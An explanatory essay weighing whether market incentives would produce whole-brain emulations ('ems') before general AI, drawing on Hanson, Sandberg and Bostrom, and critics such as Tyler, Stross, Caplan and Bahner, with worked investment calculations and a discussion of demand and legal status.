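# Would economic incentives produce simulated human minds before general AI?

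## What is being claimed, and what would count as a simulated mind

A whole-brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular brain, based on a scan of its structure, closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has built one yet. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), and in much of his later writing, that once copying a human mind became feasible, investors would pay to do it because the copy could do paid human work. Sceptics such as Tim Tyler, in *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, and Misha Belkin, in *Lena, or the road not taken* (2026), reply that buyers have little use for a simulated person and that engineered AI meets their needs sooner.

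Hanson called simulated minds "uploads" in 1994 and "bots" in 2008, and later settled on "em", short for brain emulation, as he explained to the science journalist John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*. All three words mean a running whole-brain emulation of a person. The rival technology is general AI, which is software engineered without a brain scan that can do most of the mental work people do.

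### Scan, translate, run

The usual starting point for the technical side is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It draws on a workshop that the institute held in May 2007 for neuroscientists, microscopy specialists and computer scientists, in which Hanson also took part. Sandberg and Bostrom called the report a first draft. The workshop set social and economic questions aside, so the report is a much better guide to what emulation would require than to who would buy it.

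Sandberg and Bostrom divide the job into three steps, the first of which is scanning. Technicians would preserve a brain chemically, cut it into thin slices and image every slice. This would destroy the brain, but scanning a living brain without damage looked much harder. Workshop participants roughly agreed that each point in the image should measure about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, since the thinnest nerve fibres can be 50 nanometres across or less. Researchers can use such images to draw a connectome, a map of the neurons in a brain or brain region and the junctions between them, called synapses.

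The next step is translation, in which software has to follow each neuron from slice to slice, find its synapses, identify its cell type, and estimate the parameters that determine how it responds to signals. These parameters go into a set of equations for each cell. Much of the present difficulty is in this step. Max Schons (2026) writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a single digital neuron with a few synapses already has hundreds of adjustable parameters, and that getting the biological data to set them correctly is harder than storing or computing them.

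Then a computer runs the model, updating the state of every cell from moment to moment. The model also needs a body to sense and move with, either a virtual one in a virtual world or a robot in the real one. Sandberg and Bostrom treat this as a requirement for any emulation meant to last, since people deprived of sensation or movement show mental deficits within a few days.

None of these steps requires a theory of intelligence, which is the main attraction for proponents. Hanson compares emulation to moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer can watch the old program, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same thing, which is roughly how Hanson sees ordinary AI research. Or the programmer can write an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one, and run the old program unchanged without understanding it. On this view, it is enough to know how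 each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones.

Sandberg and Bostrom define the idea more exactly. They consider a system with state x, inputs I and outputs O, where x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system *simulates* the first if, given nearly the same starting state and the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It *emulates* the first if its internal update rule is also the same as f, allowing for a relabelling of states. A brain emulation would copy f neuron by neuron, and the behaviour of the whole should follow even if no one can explain it.

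Real brains probably do not satisfy the strict version. Even three neurons can form a chaotic circuit, in which tiny initial differences grow until the outputs no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser test, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that passed would do something the original person might well have done, which is presumably all an employer would need.

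The roadmap acknowledges limits to its claim that no theory is needed. Researchers would need some understanding of brain function to know which data matter and to tell whether a model works. The approach also assumes "scale separation", meaning that below some level of detail, the finer machinery makes no difference to behaviour. If no such level exists above individual molecules or atoms, emulation may be infeasible. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues in *Everything and More* that if neurochemistry matters to the mind as well as wiring, a connectome will not be enough for an emulation, and it becomes much less clear how to build one.

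### Four things people call a mind simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish several levels of success in brain emulation. The low levels are a parts list and a complete scan. The next levels are a model that shows the full range of behaviour typical of the species, and then one that behaves recognisably like a particular individual and has most of that individual's memories and skills. Above these they place "social role-fit", where the emulation can perform all the tasks of some normally human job. This is the level that matters for an argument about markets. An emulation could do a job whether or not it was conscious, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that reaching this level seems to require no strong assumptions about metaphysics. They did not examine it closely because they found it hard to measure.

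A great deal of confusion comes from using one name for four different things.

A **whole emulation** covers the entire brain and behaves as the original would. Human examples exist only in fiction. In Sam Hughes's short story *Lena* (2021), which gave Belkin's essay its title, Miguel Acevedo has his brain scanned and released as an executable file, and millions of copies of him run at once, doing research and practical work. No one has yet made a whole emulation of even a worm. Schons thinks any viable emulation must include the wiring diagram, certain non-neuronal cells and hormone-like systems, accurate neural activity, and the rewiring that this activity causes. No existing model has all of these.

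A **partial emulation** models only some brain regions or functions, or a whole brain with some processes left out. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built one from the complete wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. They fed simulated sugar signals into the model's taste neurons and let the activity spread through the network. The firing patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced one feeding behavior and one grooming behavior. But the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering. Schons also points out that the simulated fly did not learn, fly or court.

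A **faulty emulation** is a model of a whole brain that runs but departs from the original in ways that matter, for example in memory, mood or stability. In 1994 Hanson called these "proto-uploads", brain models that are not quite good enough and fail on details such as the hormonal regulation of emotion. He thought most of them would go mad or attempt suicide. Unlike a partial emulation, which leaves something out by design, a faulty one was meant to include everything, and its builders may not know which part they got wrong.

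A **behavioural imitation** is a program trained on what a person says and does, such as a chatbot trained on a novelist's letters and interviews, and it contains no copy of anyone's brain structure. It might give many of the same answers as the novelist, and in Sandberg and Bostrom's terms it could then pass as a simulation of her conversation, but its internal update rule would be unrelated to hers. Schons makes the same point about large language models, comparing them to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping muscles.

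Some projects don't fit neatly into these categories. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. The run took around ten hours to simulate about five minutes of brain time. The researchers guessed the model's wiring by extrapolating from an MRI scan of one team member's brain that was far too coarse to show individual cells. Each simulated neuron had on average 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real figure. Although the model started from a particular person's scan, almost none of what distinguishes that person's brain from another can have survived. It seems fairest to class it as a partial emulation at most, and its neuron count is a poor measure of how close it came to a mind.

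Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains to get enough of it. A generic emulation would not have any particular lawyer's or engineer's training, and Hanson's investors would be paying in large part for workers who are already trained.

### Two claims that are easy to run together

The *conditional claim* is that markets would pursue emulations if they were available or nearly available. The *ordering claim* is that whole-brain emulation will arrive before general AI. Someone who believes that market forces will produce emulated minds before general AI must hold both claims, and must also hold that emulation will arrive first because of the money.

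The conditional claim can be true while the ordering claim is false. Suppose a human accountant costs an employer $60 an hour, and an emulated accountant working at the same speed would cost $20 an hour to run. The break-even cost, the hourly running cost at which an emulation becomes as cheap as the worker it would replace, is $60 (or $30 if the emulation runs at half speed). Any firm offered this emulation today would have an incentive to use it, so the conditional claim holds. Now suppose that good enough brain scans are not available until 2080, while engineered software can do the same accounts for $1 an hour by 2040. The ordering claim is then false, and the emulated accountant has to compete with the $1 software instead of the $60 human. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that human-level AI would not rule out emulation, but would remove some of the scientific and economic reasons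 for it.

Conversely, a government might fund the first emulation as brain research, well before general AI, even if no company wanted to hire one. Evidence for either claim is therefore weak evidence for the other.

Demand for a finished emulation also differs from demand for the steps towards it. Computers improve because of a mass market unrelated to brain emulation. Microscopy and the modelling of neurons depend on research budgets and niche uses. Sandberg and Bostrom found that a third group of tasks, such as handling huge numbers of tissue blocks and inferring a cell's function from its image, had hardly any backers outside emulation. They suggest that some intermediate products might sell, since realistic virtual test animals would be in high demand for biomedical research. But a trillion-dollar payoff for finished emulations would not by itself fund the intermediate steps. Sandberg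 and Bostrom thought major investors would probably first want solid demonstrations of the key technologies and a plausible path to profit.

The private profit from emulation can differ from its value to society. Schons values emulations chiefly as scientific instruments, for studying mental illness or running experiments digitally before trying them on living tissue. Those benefits could be very large and still earn the developer little, and Sandberg and Bostrom doubted that a firm would pursue emulation without a good prospect of owning what it developed. Emulation could also be profitable while harming many workers. In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who agrees to be copied many times, with lenders funding the copies and being repaid from their future wages. The lenders could do well, but wages for contract lawyers would collapse and many existing lawyers would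 lose their work, even though Hanson expected total wealth to rise.

### Who has argued what

In his 1994 essay, Hanson considered what would follow if AI turned out to be very hard and brain modelling arrived first, a scenario he called "rather likely". The roadmap followed in 2008, and late that year Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued at length on Hanson's blog about how machine intelligence would arrive. Yudkowsky expected a designed AI that would improve itself abruptly, while Hanson gave much more weight to emulations and to gradual change across a whole economy.

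In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) ran 100,000 scenarios based on his own guesses about computing, scanning and neuroscience. The median arrival year for emulation was 2064, assuming it is possible at all. He did not model when general AI would arrive, so his result is not direct evidence for the claim that emulation would come first. Hanson has defended that claim by comparing rates of progress. In a talk on his 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, he estimated that AI written by hand would need two to four centuries at its past pace, while he told Horgan that the technologies for emulation would probably be ready within about a century. He did not present the scenario as a firm forecast, but said it deserved a book if it had at least a one per cent chance of happening.

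The sceptics differ in what they deny. In *Three arguments against the singularity* (2011), the novelist Charlie Stross conceded that he could not prove uploading would fail. He expected machines with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain" (quoted by IEET, a technology-ethics institute). Tyler, whose undated essay must be from 2008 or later because it cites the roadmap, rejects the ordering claim and also sees little commercial incentive for emulation. Belkin goes furthest, writing that there is "unlikely to ever be economic demand" for the abilities of simulated brains. But he is writing in 2026, when engineered AI already translates, drafts reports and writes software, and he grants that in 2000 brain mapping seemed the more plausible route. His claim about demand therefore doesn't settle what an emulated worker would have been worth to a buyer without such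 software.

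## What a working emulation would be worth to investors

Hanson built his case that investors would pay for emulations over many years, in an essay, a magazine article, a blog post and a book. It has four steps:

1. An em can do a skilled worker's job.
2. Once one em exists, its owner can make more for little beyond the cost of the hardware they run on.
3. Anyone who can rent out ems for less than the human wage gains an enormous market.
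4. Investors will therefore pay for attempts to build an em well before success is likely.

Steps 1 to 3 describe a finished product, while step 4 is about paying for research years before there is anything to sell. The argument that markets will deliver emulations before general AI depends heavily on step 4.

### Labour that its owner can copy

In 1994 Hanson thought an em with only crude artificial eyes and fingers could already write novels or do mathematics, and that better bodies or virtual offices would later let ems do most other jobs. He expected programmers to face competition sooner than janitors. He conceded that early ems would have handicaps. People learn most of a job by watching and working with colleagues, and at first nearly all of an em's colleagues would be humans working at human speed, so an employer might gain little by paying for faster hardware.

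A firm that trains a human lawyer gets one lawyer, whereas a firm that trains an em can copy the result. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Hanson guessed that the first machine might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Interviewed for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he gave a formula for the wage that ems in a given job would end up earning:

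wage = hardware rental + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + premium

The premium is the extra payment needed to get at least two productive ems to compete for that type of job. With enough copies, the training cost per copy becomes very small. If it costs $1 million to train an em in contract law and 10,000 copies then go to work, training costs $100 per copy. Hanson also noted that short-lived copies save on hardware. An em that works eight hours and rests for sixteen needs three times as much computing per hour of work as a copy that works eight hours and then ends. He therefore expected most em workers to be short-lived copies, assuming the law allowed it.

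Hanson's Spectrum article uses wages, which make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, to show how large the market could be. World output was then about $50 trillion a year, so if the same share held everywhere, the world's annual wage bill would have been roughly $33 trillion. Most inventions affect only a small part of the economy. Hanson thinks even radical nanotechnology would mainly cut the capital costs of manufacturing, which made up less than a tenth of US output.

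Ordinary machines take over some tasks but make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Mass-produced cars, for example, raised the pay of the people who designed them. Hanson expected ems to be different because they would be close substitutes for people. He told MIT IDE in *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that if ems are much better than humans at any jobs, they are probably better at almost all of them.

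But the wage bill is a poor guide to what a developer would earn. In Hanson's formula, the price of em labour falls until it roughly covers the cost of the hardware. At that point employers and their customers get cheap labour, the owners of computers collect rent, and the firm that worked out how to emulate a brain may get very little. Dourado's *The behavioral economics of strong AI* accepts the basic economics and concludes that anyone who owns no capital would live at subsistence. A developer can earn exceptional profits only while human wages still set the price of labour and few rivals can undercut those wages.

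Hanson made much larger claims about growth, including that the world economy might go from doubling every 15 years to doubling every month or even every week. A reviewer at Econlib (2016) objected that monthly doubling is an extraordinary claim and that Hanson lacks the extraordinary evidence it needs. The objection seems right to me, but investors don't need monthly doubling to profit from a working emulation.

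 A small slice of the existing wage bill would be enough to make the first sellers very rich.

### Hanson's scenario, from first bets to first sales

In November 2008 Hanson posted a scenario, *Emulations Go Foom*, on his blog, Overcoming Bias. ("Foom" is slang for sudden runaway growth in machine intelligence.) The scenario begins when investors think an emulation may be feasible soon. Each group of investors estimates its chances of producing emulations of various quality and cost. An emulation that costs more to run than any human wage, adjusted for its speed, has little direct value. Exclusive rights to one that costs less than most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars.

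Hanson thought an attempt with a 1% chance of success might be worth making for society as a whole once its cost fell to about a trillion dollars. Taken literally, that means success would be worth at least $100 trillion, or about two years of world output at the time. But he did not expect anyone to make the attempt at that price, because the investors would keep only a small fraction of the gain. He also thought nobody able to direct a trillion dollars would believe the project was feasible, because too many clever-looking people make crazy claims.

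Hanson expected dozens of groups to try to build an emulation once a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. They might expect their first emulations to be very expensive but hope to cut the cost quickly. They might even expect copycats to profit more than they did and still find the prize too tempting to pass up.

Each project would first aim for as much fidelity as it could afford, to get an em that people could talk to. Since few investors tolerate a decade of losses, most projects would fail within ten years, and others would learn from their mistakes. Eventually one would produce a clearly sane and cooperative em. News of this would draw enormous investment, even if that em were very expensive to run. Hanson could not imagine many ways of emulating a brain, so he doubted that the leading project would be much more than a year ahead of its rivals.

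The leading teams would then try to make ems cheaper by simplifying the model while checking that the em stayed sane. Sales would start when the running cost fell well below the wages of some profession whose members were available for scanning. Even then, the seller might need months or years to win regulatory approval and persuade employers to reorganise their work. The first team to make a good em might not be the first to sell one, and the first to sell might later lose to a team with lower costs.

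### What a 1% chance is worth

An investor can compare the cost of an attempt with its expected payoff. The rule is to fund it if

p × s × V ÷ (1 + r)^t > C

Here p is the chance of success, V is the prize (the value of success to everyone), s is the share of the prize the investor keeps, r is the yearly return the investor requires, t is the number of years until the payoff, and C is the cost of the attempt. Hanson did not give numbers for most of these, so the inputs below are illustrative.

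Suppose the chance of success is 1% and the prize is $20 trillion, which is about seven months of the $33 trillion wage bill. The expected value to society is $200 billion. An investor who keeps 5% of the prize can expect $10 billion. If the payoff is 20 years away and the investor requires a 10% annual return, that $10 billion is worth about $1.5 billion today. The investor should back a $1 billion attempt and turn down a $2 billion one. Society would still gain from the $2 billion attempt, since its expected $200 billion is worth about $30 billion today at the same discount rate.

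Doubling one input at a time shows how much each matters:

| Input | Starting value | Doubled value | What the attempt is then worth to the investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 1% | 2% | $3.0 billion |
| Share kept | 5% | 10% | $3.0 billion |
| Prize | $20 trillion | $40 trillion | $3.0 billion |
| Required return | 10% | 20% | $0.26 billion |
| Years until payoff | 20 | 40 | $0.22 billion |

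The delay affects the result most. An investor in 2026 who accepted Sandberg's median arrival year of 2064 would expect a 38-year wait, which would make the attempt worth about $270 million.

Nobody knows the chance of success even roughly. If it were one in 100,000 instead of one in 100, the attempt would be worth about $1.5 million, too little to pay for much microscopy.

The rule is a little too strict for long projects because it assumes the full cost is paid at the start. A project that spends $150 million a year for 20 years spends $3 billion in total, but at a 10% discount rate that is worth only about $1.3 billion today. Backers can also fund the project in stages and stop if early results are bad, which makes an early start easier to justify, provided the early stages produce evidence they can trust.

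Even so, commercial money would probably come late. Hanson's scenario begins when investors think an em may be feasible *soon*, and discounting gives them a good reason to wait until then. The cost of a 1% chance has to halve about ten times to fall from a trillion dollars to a billion, and investors who are waiting for the billion-dollar price won't pay for the research that lowers it. The scenario makes a rush at the end believable, but it gives much less reason to think that markets would shorten the decades before it. They would have to do so for economic incentives to produce emulations before general AI.

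### Prestige, rented computers and governments

The economist James Miller replied on the same blog with *Billion Dollar Bots*, which gives some reasons why the first em might appear before it could make a profit. The first creators would be guaranteed a place in the history books, so once an em became possible, firms and rich individuals would build one even at a large loss.

They also wouldn't need to buy a computer. Miller imagines a group with $300 million to spend on hardware. If it rents off-peak computing and needs only 1,000 hours to prove it has an em, it could use about $3 billion worth of machines. He supposes this first em would perhaps take ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one.

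On those figures, the em would experience only about 100 hours of its own time, at $3 million an hour. It would cost about 50,000 times as much as the $60-an-hour human accountant in the earlier example. If savings came only from cheaper hardware, costs would have to halve nearly 16 times before the em was competitive. Hanson expected software savings of several orders of magnitude to come easily at first. A thousandfold saving would leave the em 50 times as expensive as the accountant, so costs would still have to halve about six times.

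Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make such savings without understanding the brain's software well enough to write an AI from scratch. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably reproduce far more detail than it needed, so much of the saving would come from removing the excess. Depending on who was right, investors could wait a few years or a few decades after the first emulation for a profitable one.

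Prestige would help fund the final demonstration but do less for the risky research beforehand, since the rich patrons Miller describes step in once an em is possible and the remaining question is who will pay for it.

Miller expected that once the first em existed, people would see years in advance that cheap ems were coming, because computing costs were falling steadily. Governments would then spend trillions on crash programmes. He worried that the American and Chinese militaries might each take large safety risks to get ahead, even if both preferred to go slowly. Hanson objected that there need not be a race to win. Even if there were a race, military spending would be weak evidence of market demand for ems, because a state seeking military advantage is not responding to the wage savings in Hanson's argument.

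### People who want to be uploaded

People who want to live on after death might also pay for ems. Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano wrote about such customers in a 2013 essay for Aeon. In the passages Hanson quotes in *Who Care About Econ Errors?*, simulated people visit Middle-earth, live in Hogwarts and keep in touch with living friends on social media. Graziano notes that some people already pay enormous sums to have their bodies frozen, and he expects people like them to pay for a place in a virtual afterlife.

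Hanson complained that Graziano looked only at demand and ignored supply. Graziano discusses who gets into the afterlife and what they do there, but not the possibility that emulated people could work and so change the economy outside it. Hanson (2009) had already complained more generally, in *The economics of brain emulations*, that technologists foresee a technology in some detail and then rely on amateur intuitions about its social effects. Graziano's newspaper article *What happens if your mind lives for ever on the internet?* (2019), published six years after the Aeon essay, still presented uploading as a kind of afterlife.

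Hanson compares the omission to writing about perpetual motion. That comparison is too strong, because Graziano was writing mainly about psychology and culture, and people might well buy what he describes. But the omission matters for investment, because the two markets work differently.

In the afterlife market, the customer is the person whose brain is scanned. Each customer needs a separate scan and enough computing to run for as long as they hope to live. They will want to keep their own memories and personality, and they can pay only what they have. In the labour market, the customer is an employer, who wants the work done and may not care whose brain was scanned. One good scan can supply a million workers, so it adds little to the cost of each. The employer pays every month, up to what a human would charge.

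If a million people each paid $1 million for an afterlife, the total would be $1 trillion, or about 3% of one year's wages worldwide on the 2008 figures. Earning it would take a million brain scans. A commenter on Hanson's post doubted that demand would be even that strong, and asked who would pay for the hardware when people often won't give up much money now to lengthen their ordinary lives.

The markets for labour and for afterlives overlap. Graziano, quoted by the blog SelfAwarePatterns in *Virtual afterlives will transform humanity* (2013), says that the copy would have the original's way of thinking and making decisions, which is what an employer would want to hire. People who hope to survive death might also be the first to volunteer for a destructive scan, so they could become the first em workers. Ems might also pay for their own afterlives. Hanson told io9 that an em could retire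 to a slow life of leisure, which would be cheap because hardware costs fall roughly in line with speed. An em running at a thousandth of human speed would need about a thousandth of the computing.

### How much the developer could keep

The 5% share in the worked example is a guess, and Hanson's own scenario suggests it could be too high. Suppose the leading project has one year of sales before rivals push prices down to cost. Employers take time to accept ems, so suppose that ems do 1% of the world's paid work that year and the developer keeps half of the revenue as profit. On the $33 trillion wage bill, the profit would be $165 billion. A 1% chance of earning that 20 years from now is worth only about $245 million today, so a billion-dollar attempt would be a bad investment.

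Theft could shorten the lead further. In 1994 Hanson worried that pirates who stole one copy of an upload might run millions more. This would be horrific for the upload, and the developer would have to compete with sellers who had paid nothing for the research.

On the other hand, being first could be very profitable. A sceptical commenter named Tim on *Emulations Go Foom*, probably Tim Tyler, said that information technology gives unusually large advantages to the first developers, who can patent it, lock customers in, or keep the program on their own servers and sell only its services. Hanson's 1994 essay suggests that if scanning a new brain costs far more than copying an existing em, copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every job before latecomers could compete. Whoever had rights over those first ems could do very well.

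Carl Shulman, another participant in the 2008 debate, thought the leading firm would do better to delay sales, because once an em engineer costs less to run than a human engineer costs to hire, the firm could secretly widen its lead by having thousands of copies work on making ems cheaper. Hanson replied that wealth from one product does not by itself make a firm better at finding the next one, and that human projects leak information. Miller added that a promising rival could also raise money, as long as investors expected it to make a profit eventually.

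Shulman also doubted that a government that understood the technology would leave it in private hands. If he was right, investors would have to worry more about losing ems to the state as ems came to look more valuable. Hanson disagreed, and expected firms and countries to adopt ems the way they adopt other things that cut costs.

A cautious investor could avoid most of these risks by letting someone else fund the research. In Hanson's Spectrum article, the people who grow rich after ems arrive include owners of real estate and of businesses that build, maintain or supply the machines. Someone who believed the whole forecast could buy land and shares in chip makers and profit whichever emulation project succeeded. If enough investors reasoned this way, emulation research would be underfunded even though they all expected it to pay off.

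### Telling a good project from a bad one

Hanson's remark about clever people making crazy claims also applies to projects seeking billions of dollars. Suppose that one project in a hundred has a 10% chance of success and the other 99 have none. If investors can't tell them apart, each project appears to have a 0.1% chance, which is worth about $150 million on the earlier assumptions. The good project is actually worth about $15 billion, but its founders may not be able to raise even $1 billion.

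Hanson expected failed projects to improve the odds for later ones by showing what not to try. But a run of expensive failures could also convince investors that the whole field was hopeless, particularly if outsiders could not see why each project had failed.

Sandberg and Bostrom expected investors to want early demonstrations. A working emulation of a small animal, for instance, would show that a team could turn a scan into behaviour, and investors could judge it without trusting the founders' theories. Investors are therefore more likely to fund emulation after a scientific breakthrough than to pay for the breakthrough itself. Once somebody had a sane, talking em, the need to trust theories would largely disappear, and the enormous investment that Hanson predicts at that stage is easy to believe.

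### A world with no other machine intelligence

When readers objected to *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson pointed out that the scenario assumed emulation without any other form of machine intelligence. He said that comparing its likelihood with that of other scenarios would take separate posts. In his 1994 essay, he made a similar assumption.

Hanson kept a version of the assumption in *The Age of Em*, where other AI is less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, leaving a substantial period of high demand for em labour. In a later talk, *What if Cheap Emulations?*, Hanson (2023) again assumed that emulations are affordable and used supply and demand to work out what would follow. This is a reasonable way to study the conditional claim, but it can't support the ordering claim, because Hanson assumes that ems arrive while their labour is still needed.

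The assumption affects how much an investor could earn from a working emulation. Tim argued in the 2008 comments that emulated brains would have "negligible economic value" because engineered minds would take the jobs, as the $1-an-hour accounting software does in the earlier example. If he were right, a developer would have to find buyers who specifically wanted a copied human.

General AI could also arrive soon after the first ems. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson described a common objection to his book, that ordinary AI would follow ems within hours and make their age too short to matter much. Even if general AI took much longer to follow, it would still reduce an investor's return. Suppose the $20 trillion prize consists of $2 trillion a year for ten years. If general AI takes over the work after one year, the prize falls to $2 trillion and the value of the 1% attempt falls from $1.5 billion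 to about $150 million.

An investor deciding in 2008 therefore needed to forecast general AI as well as emulation. Hanson expected AI progress to be slow, so he could leave his estimate of the prize's value almost unchanged. An investor who saw an even chance of general AI taking the market within the 20 years would have cut that value from $1.5 billion to about $750 million and turned down the billion-dollar attempt.

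## The case that nobody would want one

An investor who forecast both technologies correctly could still lose money if employers had no use for a copied person, and several writers think they would have none. Some object to the em itself, saying it is the wrong size for the job, has human failings, or might have a right to wages. Others say only that engineered software would do the same work better. Objections to the em itself count against the conditional claim, while the prospect of better software counts mainly against the ordering claim, because ems might still have found plenty of buyers if they had come first.

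### Too small for the buyers with money

Tyler says the organisations best placed to fund intelligent machines include search engine companies, hedge fund managers and the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. He says they typically want something enormous with superhuman abilities, not an agent the size of a human. Brain scanning would give them the controller of a fleshy robot, and they would still have to find it a real or virtual body.

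Tyler also argues that most machines sold so far make up for human weaknesses, as a calculator does for people who are slow at arithmetic. He thinks economic pressure steers developers away from competing directly with people, so the first powerful machine intelligences should appear where they complement human minds. An em has the same strengths and weaknesses as the person it was copied from, so it complements people no better than another colleague would.

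This is a reasonable account of who pays for AI research, but it leaves out most employers. A hedge fund might want a superhuman forecaster, but it also employs analysts, lawyers and accountants with ordinary human abilities. So do hospitals and building firms that would never fund an AI laboratory.

Hanson told io9 that simulated minds could also form bigger organisations than people do, because fast bosses could manage many slower subordinates. A thousand copies of a good analyst, each running at ten times human speed, could do the work of 10,000 analysts. But if the NSA wants ideas that no human analyst could have, more copies may not help, and Tyler is right about that part of the market.

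His point about complements can also favour ems. In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagined computers that beat people at many specific tasks, yet output would still fall sharply if people stopped working. The machines would do much less without a brain working alongside them, and an em could supply that brain. Machine makers may have avoided competing with people because they couldn't build machines capable of it, rather than because nobody would have paid for them.

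Hanson expected the uses of ems to spread quickly once ems were cheap. On The Jim Rutt Show, he discussed a story in which a company copies a singer's brain and sells the copies to her fans as companions. He found the product plausible, but found it implausible that ems would do nothing else, because an em cheap enough to chat with a teenager is cheap enough to do any job. This slightly overstates the case, since some jobs also need an expensive body. But employers will usually pay far more for an hour of skilled work than a fan will pay for an hour of conversation.

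Tyler grants that an em would come already trained, but he replies that developers can train other software very quickly when the training material is online or in a virtual world. This supports using rival software without showing a flaw in the em.

### Sleep, laziness and ambition

Stross's 2011 essay contains the best-known list of human traits nobody wants in a machine. He says developers who want useful work from it will leave out laziness, emotional instability, motives of its own and the need to sleep about 30% of the time. He doesn't want his self-driving car to argue about where to go, or his robot housekeeper to spend the day watching sport. Tyler gives a similar example of a toilet-cleaning robot that wants to emigrate to Australia and become a TV star.

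Stross wrote that list about engineered AI, whose designers can choose what to include. For uploading, he instead expects religious conflict and suspects that the body and its surroundings will be harder to handle than the mind. He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared a human mind in cyberspace to someone in a deep-sea diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. Software would have to turn every piece of data into something the human mind could treat as a physical object, which would add to the cost of doing business.

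The list is still a bigger problem for ems than for engineered AI, because someone who copies a brain without understanding it can't easily leave anything out. When a reader at Econlib proposed keeping the intellect and removing self-awareness, Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain they could remove to do this and keep the rest working. Mark Bahner, a frequent commenter there, had made a similar complaint to Hanson about prejudice, greed and laziness. By Bahner's account, in a comment on a post by Caplan, Hanson insisted that an em without those traits would not be an em, and Bahner told him that ems were a bad deal.

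They may be, but employers already make that deal with every person they hire. Human failings make an em less valuable than an ideal machine, but not less valuable than the human it would replace. They do raise the cost of its work. The emulated accountant from earlier costs $20 an hour to run and replaces a human at $60. If the firm has to run it around the clock to get eight hours of work, each hour of work costs $60 and the saving disappears. If the firm has to pay only for sleep, at Stross's 30%, an hour of work costs about $29. Sleep and leisure can therefore decide whether an early em is worth hiring, but even in the worst case, cutting hardware costs to a third would make up for them.

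Hanson replied the same month in *Stross on Singularity*, on Overcoming Bias, calling Stross's essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". He accepted that designers of hand-coded AI would avoid human failings where they could, and that simple unmodified uploads probably would not be competitive in the long run. But he said we can infer little from this about whether uploads will come before powerful hand-coded AI, or how long nearly unmodified uploads would dominate if they came first.

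This argument successfully defends the conditional claim, since buyers don't turn down a useful product just because a better one will exist someday. But Hanson also concedes that the market for human-like ems is probably temporary, and if general AI arrives first, that market may never exist.

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, thinks buyers could avoid most of the unwanted traits by choosing carefully whom to scan. He wrote at Econlib that they would copy humble workaholics with little personal life, so ems would differ only modestly from general AI in practice. Hanson replied in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that the most productive people he knows are not remotely robot-like, and asked Caplan to name any workers who were. He also looked at personality research for *The Future of Slavery*, also on Overcoming Bias. Docility is part of a trait called passivity,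 which goes with neuroticism, agreeableness and low openness. Of these, only agreeableness suggests better work in most jobs.

Buyers may not need such extreme selection. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. People with ordinary personalities can evidently work very long hours, whether or not they enjoy it.

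Someone can doubt that ems will emerge without doubting the demand for them, as Caplan does. In his 2016 reply to Hanson at Econlib, he said he could believe in a 1% chance of ems emerging within a century, but he expects their owners to profit handsomely if they do.

### Would an em have to be paid?

Bahner's main objection is legal. In a comment at Econlib (2016), he predicts that an emulated brain will first demand the same treatment as other human brains, including the minimum wage. He would instead build a more powerful version of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, which has no feelings and doesn't care how people treat it. Stross raises the moral side of this problem by asking whether shutting down a conscious program would be murder. He thinks society might restrict work on conscious programs as tightly as destructive research on human embryos.

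Half of Bahner's objection assumes that somebody can build Super-Watson, a rival technology. Even if nobody can, the other half still applies, because a developer may spend a billion dollars creating an em who can then resign if the law treats ems as people.

Caplan, by contrast, expects legal systems not to treat ems as human, because most people won't see them that way. In another post (Econlib, 2016), he expects people to treat ems much as they treat videogame characters, and cites *Twilight Zone* episodes in which attitudes change once a character turns out to be a machine. A commenter responded with a short story about a man who feels terrible after hurting a cleaning robot that shrieks and bleeds. Fiction is weak evidence on either side, and nobody knows how courts would treat a machine with a person's memories.

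If courts did allow people to own simulated minds, Caplan thinks ownership would be profitable. An owner could give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, see how much they achieved, and then demand the same from every other copy. He cites Stalin's nuclear scientists as an example of terror motivating complex work. Hanson replies that full control suits jobs such as rowing a galley or picking cotton. When work needed judgement or creativity, slave owners more often gave their slaves some discretion and let them keep some income.

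Monitoring would also be hard. Peter McCluskey, another commenter on Caplan's post, points out that if a human checked on fast ems once a day, three or four years might pass for the ems between checks. He compares them to sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago. Caplan's test also assumes that the next task resembles the last one, which is more likely for processing invoices than for designing a new engine.

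Ownership matters even less if wages fall as far as Hanson expects. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, on Overcoming Bias, he quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who argued that enslaving a man is pointless unless he would earn substantially more as a free worker than it costs to keep him. If em wages were close to the cost of the hardware, employers would get cheap labour whether or not the ems were free, so Bahner is wrong that employers would necessarily save nothing by using ems with a right to wages.

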